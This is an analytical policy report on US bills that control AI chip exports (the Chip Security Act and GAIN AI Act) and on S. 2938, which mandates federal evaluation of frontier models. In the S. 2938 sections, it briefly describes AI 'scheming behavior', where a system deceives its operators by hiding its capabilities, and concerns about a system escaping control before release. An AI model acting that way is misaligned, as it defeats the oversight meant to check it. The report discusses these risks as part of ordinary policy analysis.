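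| | As introduced, May 2025 | Draft substitute, July 2025 | Reported by House committee, March 2026 | Huizenga amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the mechanism must verify | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | Same as March 2026 |
| Methods the text lists | None in particular | Audits, company certifications, pings, others | Audits, company attestations, pings, others | Audits, company attestations, pings, others |
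| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year | One year, with a study due after 210 days |
| Limit on the requirement | Feasible techniques | Feasible techniques | Also "to the maximum extent practicable" | Also only as far as the department's study recommends |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a July 2025 draft that would have replaced the whole bill, made its biggest change to the list of methods for verifying where chips are. Exporters could use periodic audits where the chips are kept, or certifications from an American company that keeps secure control of them. Certification suits a company like Microsoft, which runs its own data centers abroad and knows where its chips are. Audits suit data centers that keep their computers off the internet, where a ping could not reach them. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety,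 cites these options as proof that the bill is flexible, and stresses that companies rather than the government would show where their chips are.

This flexibility means the Commerce Department could accept a weak method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March 2026 text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random or at short notice, so a company could move the evidence before the auditors arrive. Rehman says she has no legal training, but this objection doesn't require any. By contrast, Infobae cites a September 2026 finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, that pinging is also the cheapest option. If that's right, exporters would have less reason to prefer audits.

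The drafters also addressed fears of a kill switch, a feature that would let someone disable a chip remotely. Cotton's bill had asked for a study of ways to alter illegally acquired chips, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), Huizenga's late-August draft for that year's defense bill, left the study out. Both 2025 House drafts also state that nothing in the act should be read as requiring the secretary to impose a kill switch or a location check built into the hardware. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches and back doors, but the provision only says that the act does not require a kill switch and does not ban one.

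Under any of these versions, officials who found a smuggled chip in China could not use the verification system to turn it off. Foster wants to go further, and told MIT Technology Review that in 2027 he would propose requiring advanced chips to check for a valid operating license before they connect, according to Infobae.

Huizenga's latest version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is the most cautious of the four. The department would study the options first, report to Congress after 210 days, propose rules after 270 days and finish them within a year. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies. Cotton's bill would have required license holders to report diversion, and FDD Action's summary of the March 2026 text still describes mandatory reporting, but in the June amendment the final rule "may include" a duty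 to report when a check fails. The secretary could also waive any requirement with 30 days' notice to Congress, but only after finding that the requirement unduly burdens American competitiveness, that it conflicts with national security, and that other export powers have not dealt with foreign competitors' chips.

One of the looser provisions in Huizenga's amendment fits the technology better than Cotton's bill did. Cotton's bill required verification of a chip's location, which pinging often can't determine exactly. The amendment requires a reliable way to tell whether someone has diverted the chip to a destination of concern, meaning a country under an American arms embargo or any other country the secretary names. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, that is good enough evidence that it isn't in China.

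The Senate's FY2027 defense bill includes the Chip Security Act. As of 3 December 2026, Congress had not decided whether to keep the act in the bill (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*).

### What the GAIN AI Act would require

Banks and Warren proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act to restrict legal chip sales to China. They filed it in 2025 as Senate amendment 3714 to the FY2026 defense bill.

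The *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, as printed in the Congressional Record, claims in its findings that demand for advanced chips far exceeds supply and that Americans are "forced to wait many months, if not longer, to acquire the latest chips". It also claims that chip companies sell to countries under an American arms embargo, or to countries close to them, and that those orders use up factory capacity that could serve American buyers. Nvidia disputes that its foreign sales have this effect.

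The bill requires a license to export any "advanced integrated circuit", except to countries on three lists in the export regulations, most of them American allies or partners. Further rules apply to sales to a country under a comprehensive American arms embargo or to a "country of concern". The bill doesn't name China, but the United States has had an arms embargo on it since 1989. A country of concern is one that the director of national intelligence judges to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country. Djibouti, which has had a Chinese naval base since 2017, is an obvious candidate.

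To get a license for one of those countries, an exporter would have to certify that it had:

- posted a notice of the planned sale, with the price and quantity, where Americans could see it
- given Americans at least 15 business days to ask for all or some of the chips on the same terms
- given preference to any who asked

The seller would also have to certify that it had no backlog of American requests for that chip or a comparable one, that it could not foresee the sale creating a backlog or reducing production for Americans, and that it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms. The department would have to deny the license without this certification and could still deny it with one. Within 90 days of enactment, the department would have to write regulations, set up an online portal for the notices, and explain how to combine several small American requests into one order.

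The bill's definition of an advanced chip uses two measures from the existing export rules. Total processing performance is roughly the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Performance density is that figure divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip counts as advanced if it meets any one of three tests. Nvidia's H20, the chip at the center of the dispute in 2025, shows why the third test is included. It performs about 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 2,368.

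| Test in the GAIN AI Act | Nvidia H20, by published specifications | Does the H20 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Total performance of at least 2,400 and density of at least 1.6 | 2,368 and about 2.9 | No, by 32 points |
| Total performance of at least 1,600 and density of at least 3.2 | 2,368 and about 2.9 | No |
| Memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, or a high enough connection speed to other chips | About 4,000 gigabytes per second | Yes |

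Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can read its stored data, and it matters most when a company runs a finished model for its users. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limits on raw performance but kept its memory fast. Banks and Warren's third test would cover the H20 and any successor designed the same way.

The bill states that American policy should be to deny export licenses altogether for stronger chips, those with a total performance of 4,800 or more. The H100's total performance is nearly 16,000. But this policy statement is in the "sense of Congress" section, which does not bind the department. The binding part would require the same certification for an H100 as for an H20.

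### One order from Shanghai

Suppose a chip company agrees to sell 10,000 H20s to a cloud provider in Shanghai for $12,000 each. Under the GAIN AI Act, it would have to post the price and quantity on the portal and wait three weeks. If a startup in Ohio asked for 1,500 of the chips in that time and an American university asked for 500, the company would have to sell them those 2,000 first, at the same price. It could then apply for a license to send the other 8,000 to Shanghai.

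Now suppose that a company in Texas ordered 3,000 chips of a comparable model last spring and is still waiting. It never looked at the portal and doesn't want H20s. The seller still can't truthfully certify that it has no backlog of American requests for a "comparable" chip, so the department must deny the license for all 8,000. To make the sale, the seller would have to fill the Texas order, then show that making chips for Shanghai wouldn't leave other Americans waiting. The outcome would therefore depend heavily on which chips the department treated as comparable, a word the bill does not define.

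The backlog rule would probably restrict sales more than the first-refusal rule, which gets most of the attention. The act would delay a sale to China by about three weeks when chips are plentiful, but would come close to a ban when they are scarce. If the shortage is as severe as Banks and Warren's findings describe, the bill would stop most sales of advanced chips to China until supply caught up.

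The GAIN AI Act does not require American buyers to use the chips in the United States. A US cloud company could exercise its right to a Shanghai customer's order and put the chips in a data center in Malaysia. That would keep the chips out of China, but it would not necessarily get more of them to American startups and universities.

### The goals in the texts

Both bills set out their goals in a "sense of Congress" section, but with different emphases. In Cotton's bill, the goals that concern rivalry are that American technology should be the foundation of AI worldwide, and that protecting exported chips will "bolster the competitiveness of the United States". Others concern smuggling, including better compliance with export law and detection of diverted chips. Another concerns larger sales abroad, since better detection could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more partner countries.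 China and other rivals are not named in these goals. The July 2025 draft added a finding about illegal diversion to the People's Republic of China, and the June 2026 amendment would have the Pentagon report each year on how China's missile force uses AI.

The GAIN AI Act mainly aims to secure chip supply so that American companies, small businesses and universities are "in the best position to innovate", and it does not mention smuggling. The bill addresses rivalry through its list of countries that have to wait behind American buyers. Both bills still count as competition-driven because their stated purpose is to keep American AI ahead, either by denying chips to rivals or by serving Americans first.

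Neither bill mentions AGI or superintelligence, and neither would regulate AI models or their developers. Some supporters have other reasons for wanting the controls. The CAIS Action Fund's parent organization is best known for warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but the fund's argument for the Chip Security Act focuses on chips being diverted to foreign adversaries.

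## The case against the chip bills

Sponsors of the chip bills want the United States to beat China in AI by keeping advanced chips away from it. Opponents say they share that goal, but they want American companies to sell chips as widely as possible so that the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology. Nvidia and the chip industry's trade groups hold this view, along with several think tank writers and, in 2025, senior officials in the Trump administration.

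### The argument for selling widely

Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer, sets out much of the argument in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He quotes Sacks, who said officials should ask of any export control, "does this help the American tech stack dominate the world?" The tech stack is the chips plus the software and services that run on them. A country that buys Nvidia's chips trains its engineers on Nvidia's software, so switching later is expensive. Sacks worried that in five years poorer countries would be running DeepSeek's models on Huawei's computers.

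Designing a chip costs about the same however many the company sells, so foreign sales also help pay for research on the next one. Howell argues that export controls waste engineers' time on designing weaker chips that the rules allow, which he calls "innovation in reverse". Huang told reporters that offering Chinese buyers only weaker chips would drive them away without slowing Beijing, according to The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition*.

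Opponents also cite satellite export rules as a precedent. In 1998 Todd Tiahrt, then a Republican congressman from Kansas, voted for a defense bill that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the American rules. Tiahrt wrote in Townhall in November 2026 that Congress took nearly 15 years to loosen the law. By then the Defense and State departments had concluded that the law was hurting American industry and national security.

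Tiahrt's example is a good warning about writing export rules into law, where officials can't adjust them. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment partly meets this objection, since it would let the commerce secretary waive the Chip Security Act's requirements in some circumstances. The example is less useful for predicting what will happen with chips, because European companies could already build good satellites in 1998, while China still can't match Nvidia's best chips, partly because the United States and its allies also withhold the most advanced chipmaking machines.

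### Has Huawei gained?

The opponents' best recent evidence is the research firm IDC's count of AI accelerators (chips for training and running AI models) shipped in China. The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* gives the 2026 figures, along with percentage changes that imply the 2025 figures for Nvidia and the whole market.

| Accelerators shipped in China | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
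|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 1.2 million | 678,000 |
| Huawei | More than 300,000 | 572,000 |
| All companies | About 1.9 million | 2.008 million |

Nvidia's shipments fell by 44 percent, but other companies, most of them Chinese, more than made up the difference. Huang says American policy forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei.

It's uncertain how much of this was due to American policy. The Chinese government requires companies to get approval before importing even the Nvidia chips that Washington allows. Late in 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, but by mid-2026 those sales made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue, according to *Глава Huawei* in the Russian-language ServerNews. Opponents can reply that the looser rules came too late to bring customers back, since ServerNews also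 reports that Beijing began pushing companies toward domestic chips after Washington restricted the H20. That is plausible, but China had been spending heavily on its own chip industry for years before the H20 restrictions.

IDC's figures also measure the number of chips, not how powerful each one is. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said its chips outsell Nvidia's in China, but the company can't meet demand even there and plans no major expansion abroad. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60 percent, citing a shortage of components. Leading Chinese developers still train their models on Nvidia chips and use Chinese ones mainly to run finished models. Sacks had warned that Chinese chips would soon compete with American ones worldwide, but in 2026 that had not yet happened. If Chinese developers still need Nvidia chips for training, withholding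 those chips slows them down.

### Did American buyers lack chips?

The GAIN AI Act's findings claim that Americans wait many months for the latest chips, but opponents say nobody has shown this. Howell quotes Nvidia as saying, "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world." He also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July 2025 that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years.

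Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that electricity is a tighter limit than chips. It cites Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, who said in October 2025 that the company had been short of space and power rather than chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said that "maybe the bottleneck is power" but that it might at some point move to chips. The article discloses that both companies donate to Brookings, but the executives were speaking on public investor calls, where they had legal reasons to be accurate.

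Their remarks show that two of the world's richest buyers had enough chips, but they are poor evidence about startups and universities, the buyers Banks and Warren said they wanted to help. Huang gave the sponsors some support on 19 November 2025, when he announced Nvidia's quarterly results and said that "cloud GPUs are sold out". GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia makes for AI, and startups that can't afford their own usually rent them from cloud companies.

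But sales to China may not have caused the shortage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control* points out that Chinese buyers could get only the cut-down H20, while Americans could buy the H100, the H200 and the newer Blackwells. A company waiting for Blackwells would gain little from first refusal on H20s. The sponsors would have to show that making H20s used up factory capacity or memory that could have gone into better chips. Brown's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans as Debate Over AI Chips Race* quotes Warren accusing Nvidia of wanting to "favor Chinese manufacturers over American companies that need access to those high-quality chips", but Warren did not name any such company. The H200 sales the administration later allowed compete more directly with American orders, but they were too small by mid-2026 to explain long waits.

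### The diffusion rule and the price of chips

Howell mainly compares the GAIN AI Act to the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which let a small group of close allies buy advanced chips freely, set tight limits on most other countries, and barred sales to China and Russia. The Trump administration dropped the rule before its compliance date of 15 May 2025, citing the likely harm to American chipmakers. Howell says the act would bring back the rule's key features. Both measures try to save chips for Americans, but the diffusion rule limited sales to most of the world, while the act's first-refusal rule covers about two dozen countries, by Brookings' count. Howell also says Chinese buyers could otherwise get the H20 chip without restriction, which stopped being true when the Commerce Department required a license in April 2025.

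Brookings argues that giving American buyers first refusal could lower the prices US chipmakers get in China. A Chinese company that knows an American buyer can take its deal at the last minute has less reason to bargain seriously and may offer less. The public notices would also show foreign chipmakers what their American rivals charge, which would help them undercut those prices. An American chipmaker could avoid these problems by leaving China, but its competitors would then get the market.

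The loss in revenue is probably limited, because an American buyer who steps in pays the same price, and otherwise the sale is only delayed. The rule would still harm bargaining and secrecy, and China is by far the biggest market it would affect.

Brookings is more convincing on the act's wording. A seller would have to forecast backlogs for the next 12 months. The act measures a backlog against "commercially standard" delivery times, which a company and an official could easily judge differently. A company that guessed wrong about demand would have to defend its guess to officials who already knew the outcome. A delay at a factory the company doesn't own could also create a backlog.

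### Are location checks untested?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) represents 99 percent of the American chip industry by revenue, according to its vice president, Isaacs (2025). SIA (2026) opposed the Chip Security Act, arguing that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine global trust in American chips. In July 2025, it and other trade groups had asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to wait for a full technical review, Transformer reports. They argued that a successful demonstration in a controlled setting doesn't show that a method will work across millions of chips, in data centers with poor internet connections or none, when some owners are trying to cheat.

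The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law adds that smugglers could easily fake some kinds of location data. It also compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the American government to read messages. Only one commercial phone used it. The CAIS Action Fund replies that ping software would not read anyone's data and that companies, not the government, would hold the location records. That is a good answer for pings, but the comparison had more force against Cotton's original bill, which asked for a study of ways to alter smuggled chips. Shao (2026), in a New York University law journal, argues that the bill's ambiguous language and lack of enforcement mechanisms could harm the chip industry without making the country safer.

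By late 2026, chipmakers' own use of tracking had weakened the claim that the technology was untested. Alphabet already tracks its in-house AI chips across its data centers, two sources told Reuters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that a small outside team built a ping system for Nvidia's H100 in a few weeks from ready-made software. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool estimates a chip's location partly from network delays, as pinging does.

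In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to enroll in Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it announced a similar requirement for some specialized AI cloud companies outside the United States. Nvidia says more than 100,000 GPUs are already covered, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia had worried that foreign customers would distrust trackable chips, but it now requires tracking for some kinds of business.

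The SIA is still right that none of these trials tested the software against a determined smuggler, and customers install Nvidia's tool themselves.

### How many chips do smugglers take to China?

Huang said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By October 2026, according to Infobae, Nvidia was saying that the diversion authorities had uncovered was insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing power China already had. On 3 December 2026 Huang conceded to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed "our customers' customers' customer" and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything.

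The available figures measure different things. The CAIS Action Fund cites an estimate for 2024, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one for 2024 and 2025 combined. The Russian-language report *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026) gives the value of the servers in the Super Micro case, and Tom's Hardware summarizes an investigation by the nonprofit C4ADS.

| What the figure covers | Amount | Kind of evidence |
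|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China in 2024 | 140,000, worth $5–7 billion | Estimate |
| Chips smuggled into China in 2024–2025 | More than 450,000 | Estimate |
| Servers in the Super Micro case | About $2.5 billion | Prosecutors' allegation |
| Nvidia GPUs that C4ADS traced on regional trade routes, 2022–2025 | $13.4 million | Investigation of transactions |
| Hardware purchases C4ADS linked to Megaspeed, a Singapore company | $4.6 billion | Investigation; diversion unproven |

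Whether smuggling is negligible depends on how powerful the smuggled chips are. The two-year estimate works out to about 112,000 chips every six months. If each was as powerful as a typical Huawei chip, smuggling added about a fifth as much computing power as Huawei's shipments in the first half of 2026. If each was as powerful as five Huawei chips, which is McGuire's ratio for the best American and Huawei chips, smuggling added about as much as Huawei did. This calculation compares figures from different years and relies on an uncertain estimate, but even a fifth would not be negligible.

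Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed show how hard it is for a seller to keep track of its chips. In November 2026 Huang said that Nvidia had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its GPUs and "counted every one". In December he told senators, "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes", and said that Nvidia had then stopped selling to the company. Both statements could be true if the uncounted chips were still in storage. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Chips still in boxes can't respond to pings either, but months without a response after delivery would be a warning.

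### Facts that would settle the dispute

The argument about Huawei depends mostly on China's output of comparable chips. Besides the number of chips, Congress would need to know how much computing power Chinese factories can produce each year, how much of it is good enough for training, and how much is left to export. If Huawei could soon supply China's training needs and still export in volume, blocking American sales would mostly give it customers, but if its shortage lasts, the controls are probably slowing Chinese developers.

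The case for the Chip Security Act depends largely on the share of exported chips that end up in China illegally. The Commerce Department could estimate this share by inspecting a random sample of foreign data centers and comparing the chips there with sales records. Hiring more investigators might be a cheaper solution than checks on every exporter if the share is well under 1 percent, but it probably wouldn't be enough if the share is 10 percent.

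The case for the GAIN AI Act depends on how long American buyers of each size wait for each chip model, which chipmakers could report from their order books. Congress would also need to know whether chips made for China use the same scarce memory and factory time as the chips Americans are waiting for.

The government should test the SIA's doubts by paying skilled engineers to try to make a few hundred chips appear to be somewhere else. The study in Huizenga's June 2026 amendment could include such a trial.

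## The case for mandatory federal evaluation of advanced AI

The chip bills would control who can buy American hardware, but they would not limit what American companies build with it. Two small groups of senators also wanted the federal government to oversee the most powerful American models, and between 2023 and 2025 they published two frameworks and introduced two bills. The most recent bill, Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), would require developers to take part in an Energy Department testing program before releasing such a model.

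### From licenses to tests

Hawley and Blumenthal first proposed licensing, in principles for a future law that they published in September 2023. Companies that developed sophisticated AI models or models for high-risk uses would have to register with an independent oversight body, according to Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023). The body could audit companies that applied for a license, and people could sue companies that violated their privacy or civil rights, according to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*. The framework also called for limits on AI exports to adversaries, an idea that Hawley moved to his separate China bill in 2025.

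Blumenthal called the framework "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" and hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The testing bill came two years later and had no licensing requirement. The director of the Georgetown think tank CSET had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new body "to license AI software", but CSET noted that Congress would have to define its terms first. Testing is easier to start with because an agency can collect results before anyone has agreed on what counts as passing, whereas it needs a standard for refusing licenses before it can issue them.

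The second group of senators concentrated on weapons. On 16 April 2024 Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King wrote to the leaders of Schumer's AI working group to propose federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of the most advanced models, as King's office announced in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024). Their letter, published by Sen. Jack Reed's office (2024), listed four extreme risks that developers would have to guard against: biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. An existing agency or a new coordinating body would provide the oversight. The senators noted that companies with very large computing clusters already had to report them to the government, but that requirement came from an order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025.

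Schumer's group mostly avoided the subject in its May 2024 roadmap. "There's been no action taken yet," Romney complained afterward in Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that believes advanced AI could wipe out humanity, argued in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) that the senators had planned for people who misuse AI but not for AI that its own developers can't control.

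In December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, turned the framework into the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the bill a "launchpad for action next Congress". His description was realistic, since the announcement appeared in the Benton Institute's *Sens. Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation* (2024) on 20 December, two weeks before that Congress ended, the bill lapsed and Romney retired.

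### What S. 2938 would require

Hawley introduced S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025, with Blumenthal as cosponsor. It covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion calculations). One Nvidia H100 chip running at top speed would need about 14 million hours to do that many, so only a few companies could afford such a run in 2025.

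Computing power is easy to measure, because a developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, but it is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The chip hours that Nvidia reported for DeepSeek's V3 come to at most a fifth of the threshold, so S. 2938 would almost certainly not have covered either V3 or R1. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it, which is as hard as passing any other law.

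Developers of covered systems would have two duties. They would have to take part in a new Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Energy Department, and they would have to give the department whatever it needed for the program when it asked. That could include:

- the system's code
- the data used to train it
- its weights
- the software that runs it
- details of its design and training

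No one could deploy a system without meeting both duties. The bill defines deploying as releasing, selling or giving access to a system outside the developer's custody, including by publishing its weights. The fine for breaking either the duties or the ban would be at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

The bill does not give the Energy Department power to approve or reject a model. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on releasing a model until it meets "required safety criteria", but the bill contains no such criteria. A developer that joins the program and supplies the required materials can release its model whatever the tests find. The main uncertainty is what "participate" means, since the bill doesn't define it. If the department decided that participating meant waiting for the results, it could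 delay a release for as long as its tests took, and the bill sets no deadline for them.

The department would have 90 days from enactment to set up the program. Its tests, some of them classified, would estimate how likely each system was to be involved in an "adverse AI incident". These include loss of control, use as a weapon by an enemy, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives the people who run it, for example by hiding what it can do. Serious harm to civil liberties, economic competition or labor markets also counts. Testers would have to attack each model's safeguards at least as skillfully as they expected real attackers to. Independent experts would also assess the models where feasible, and each developer would get a formal report on its model.

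Some of the definitions are very broad. "Loss of control" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, which would cover a chatbot that writes 300 words when the user asked for 200. This breadth would be a serious flaw in a licensing law, but it matters less in a testing program because the department would only be collecting data. Testers would still need a way to separate trivial failures from dangerous ones.

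Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures, licensing requirements and ways to monitor the use of AI hardware and cloud computing, and cover options for dealing with superintelligence. Hawley and Blumenthal were therefore still interested in licensing, but wanted test results first. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

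The Senate referred S. 2938 to the Commerce Committee on the day Hawley introduced it. The committee had not voted on it by the end of 2025. The printed text records only the referral, so it is unclear whether the committee held a hearing on the bill.

### One model from training to release

Suppose Congress enacts S. 2938 and a US company begins training a model 100 days later, planning to use 2 × 10^26 operations. The company doesn't have to tell anyone. If Energy Department officials hear about the run, they can ask for details of the model's design and training data, but the company might argue that its duties begin only when the run passes 10^26 operations.

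Training finishes on day 200, and the company's engineers start using the model to write software. This isn't deployment, because the model hasn't left the company. The department can now demand the weights, but it can't stop the engineers from using the model.

The company wants to sell access to the model on day 260. It joins the program and hands over the weights, and the department's testers find that a patient user can get useful help from the model in making a nerve agent. They report this formally and recommend a stronger filter. Unless the department takes the stricter view of "participate", the company can release the model on schedule without the stronger filter.

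If the company had withheld the weights and released the model anyway, it would owe at least $30 million after a month and $365 million after a year. The bill punishes a refusal to cooperate but not the release of a dangerous model.

On day 360, the secretary sends Congress the first plan for permanent oversight. The nerve agent finding would be a strong argument for giving the department authority to block releases, but the model would stay on sale until Congress acted.

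### The sponsors' case

In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by his office, Sen. Josh Hawley argued that the risks of AI were growing "unchecked and underreported". Blumenthal said that companies had rushed unsafe products to market, often without basic testing. Both emphasized threats to jobs and civil liberties as well as national security, which probably gave the bill wider appeal than the 2024 proposals on weapons.

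The best argument from supporters of mandatory evaluation is that companies know far more than Congress about what their models can do and have a commercial reason to describe the dangers selectively. CAISI's tests are voluntary, so a company can decline one it expects to do badly on, and the companies that agree are likely to be the careful ones. Mandatory tests would apply to every developer above the threshold, so a careful company would no longer lose time to a rival that skipped them.

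S. 2938 is also a modest answer to the common worry that Congress will regulate AI before it understands it. One stated purpose of its program is to base regulatory decisions on "empirical testing". Hawley and Blumenthal proposed seven years of evidence gathering and a yearly recommendation that Congress could ignore, rather than trying to settle in advance which models were too dangerous to release.

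In MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*, Carson argued that if AI companies are right that their systems could surpass human intelligence, federal oversight is plainly necessary. Companies that tell investors they are close to building superhuman AI can't easily tell Congress that testing it is pointless. If the companies are wrong about their systems, the tests will find little, and the country will have lost some money and engineers' time.

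### Is the burden too heavy?

A company that trains a covered model from scratch can afford to take part in the evaluation. If the chips always ran at top speed, training would take 14 million H100 hours, which would cost $28 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Real training runs cost several times as much because the chips don't stay at top speed. Answering the department's questions would cost much less.

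S. 2938 also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold, with no exemption for small companies. If a large company published the weights of such a model, a ten-person startup that retrained it to read medical records could become a covered developer. The startup would need to join the program before selling its product, and would face the same minimum fine of $1 million a day. Applying the bill only above a minimum level of revenue or spending would fix this problem without exempting any of the major developers.

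Delay is the more serious problem for large companies. AI developers often release models within weeks of one another, so a company could lose customers while waiting for a slow test, and an understaffed program would be slow. S. 2938 does not authorize any money for the program or limit how long a test can take. Requiring the department to finish each test within 60 days would answer most of this objection.

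Covering fewer companies would not help if the tests were poor. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a different proposal, warned that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a program that tests for all of these. Because a bad result would not block a release, an unreliable test would do less harm than under a licensing law. However, a reassuring result from a weak test could mislead Congress, and companies would be free to advertise it.

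### Would the government keep the models safe?

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. S. 2938 would let one department collect the weights of every leading American model, and that collection would obviously interest foreign spies. The bill has no rules on how the department must store the weights, who may see them, or what happens if they leak. It also doesn't mention trade secrets, though existing law gives trade secrets some protection from public records requests.

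The Energy Department has long experience with dangerous secrets, since it runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons. S. 2938 also doesn't require the department to take copies of model weights. Developers must supply materials the program needs, so testers could work on the developer's computers and ask for weights only when a test required them. That would be safer, but it would also make it easier for a company to interfere with a test or show testers a better-behaved version of its model. Requiring testers to work on isolated computers, with developers' staff kept out, would reduce both risks.

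### Why the Energy Department?

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, S. 2938, assigns evaluation to the Department of Energy, which has supercomputers, classified facilities and staff who understand nuclear weapons. These are advantages in judging whether a model gives dangerous help with a weapon, because testers need to know the secret details that the model might get right. The bill does not mention CAISI, the Commerce Department office that already works with AI companies and has staff who test their models. The two offices would compete for a small pool of experts.

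The Department of Energy is an odd choice for the other half of the program's work, because its physicists have no special knowledge of labor markets, civil liberties or economic competition, all of which S. 2938 would have them assess. Sponsors of the main alternatives, from Romney's group in 2024 to the House members who wrote bills in 2026, preferred the Commerce Department. A reasonable compromise would have CAISI run the program and send the classified weapons tests to the Energy Department's laboratories.

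### What happens before release?

MIRI supported S. 2938, but *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), by a member of its staff, describes a large gap in the bill. Developers would not have to disclose anything before they began training a model or using it inside the company. MIRI worries most about a system escaping control, which could happen before the system was offered for sale. A company could also use an unreleased model for months to help build the next one.

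This criticism is slightly overstated, because the bill defines a covered developer as one that designs or owns an advanced system, "including by taking steps to initiate a training run". The secretary could therefore arguably demand information during training, and could certainly demand it about a finished model that a company was using internally. But the bill would not require the company to tell the department that the model existed, and the ban applies only to release.

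Congress could close most of the gap by requiring developers to notify the department when they begin a run above the threshold and again before internal use. Companies would object that a training run isn't a product and that news of one is commercially sensitive. A confidential notice would be a small burden compared with handing over the weights. Whether the department should be able to stop internal use is a harder question, because that would involve the government in a company's own research. MIRI's staff member accepted that the eventual permanent framework would probably cover systems still in development, but wanted the testing program to have information about them from the start.

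### The 2026 alternative: published plans and outside audits

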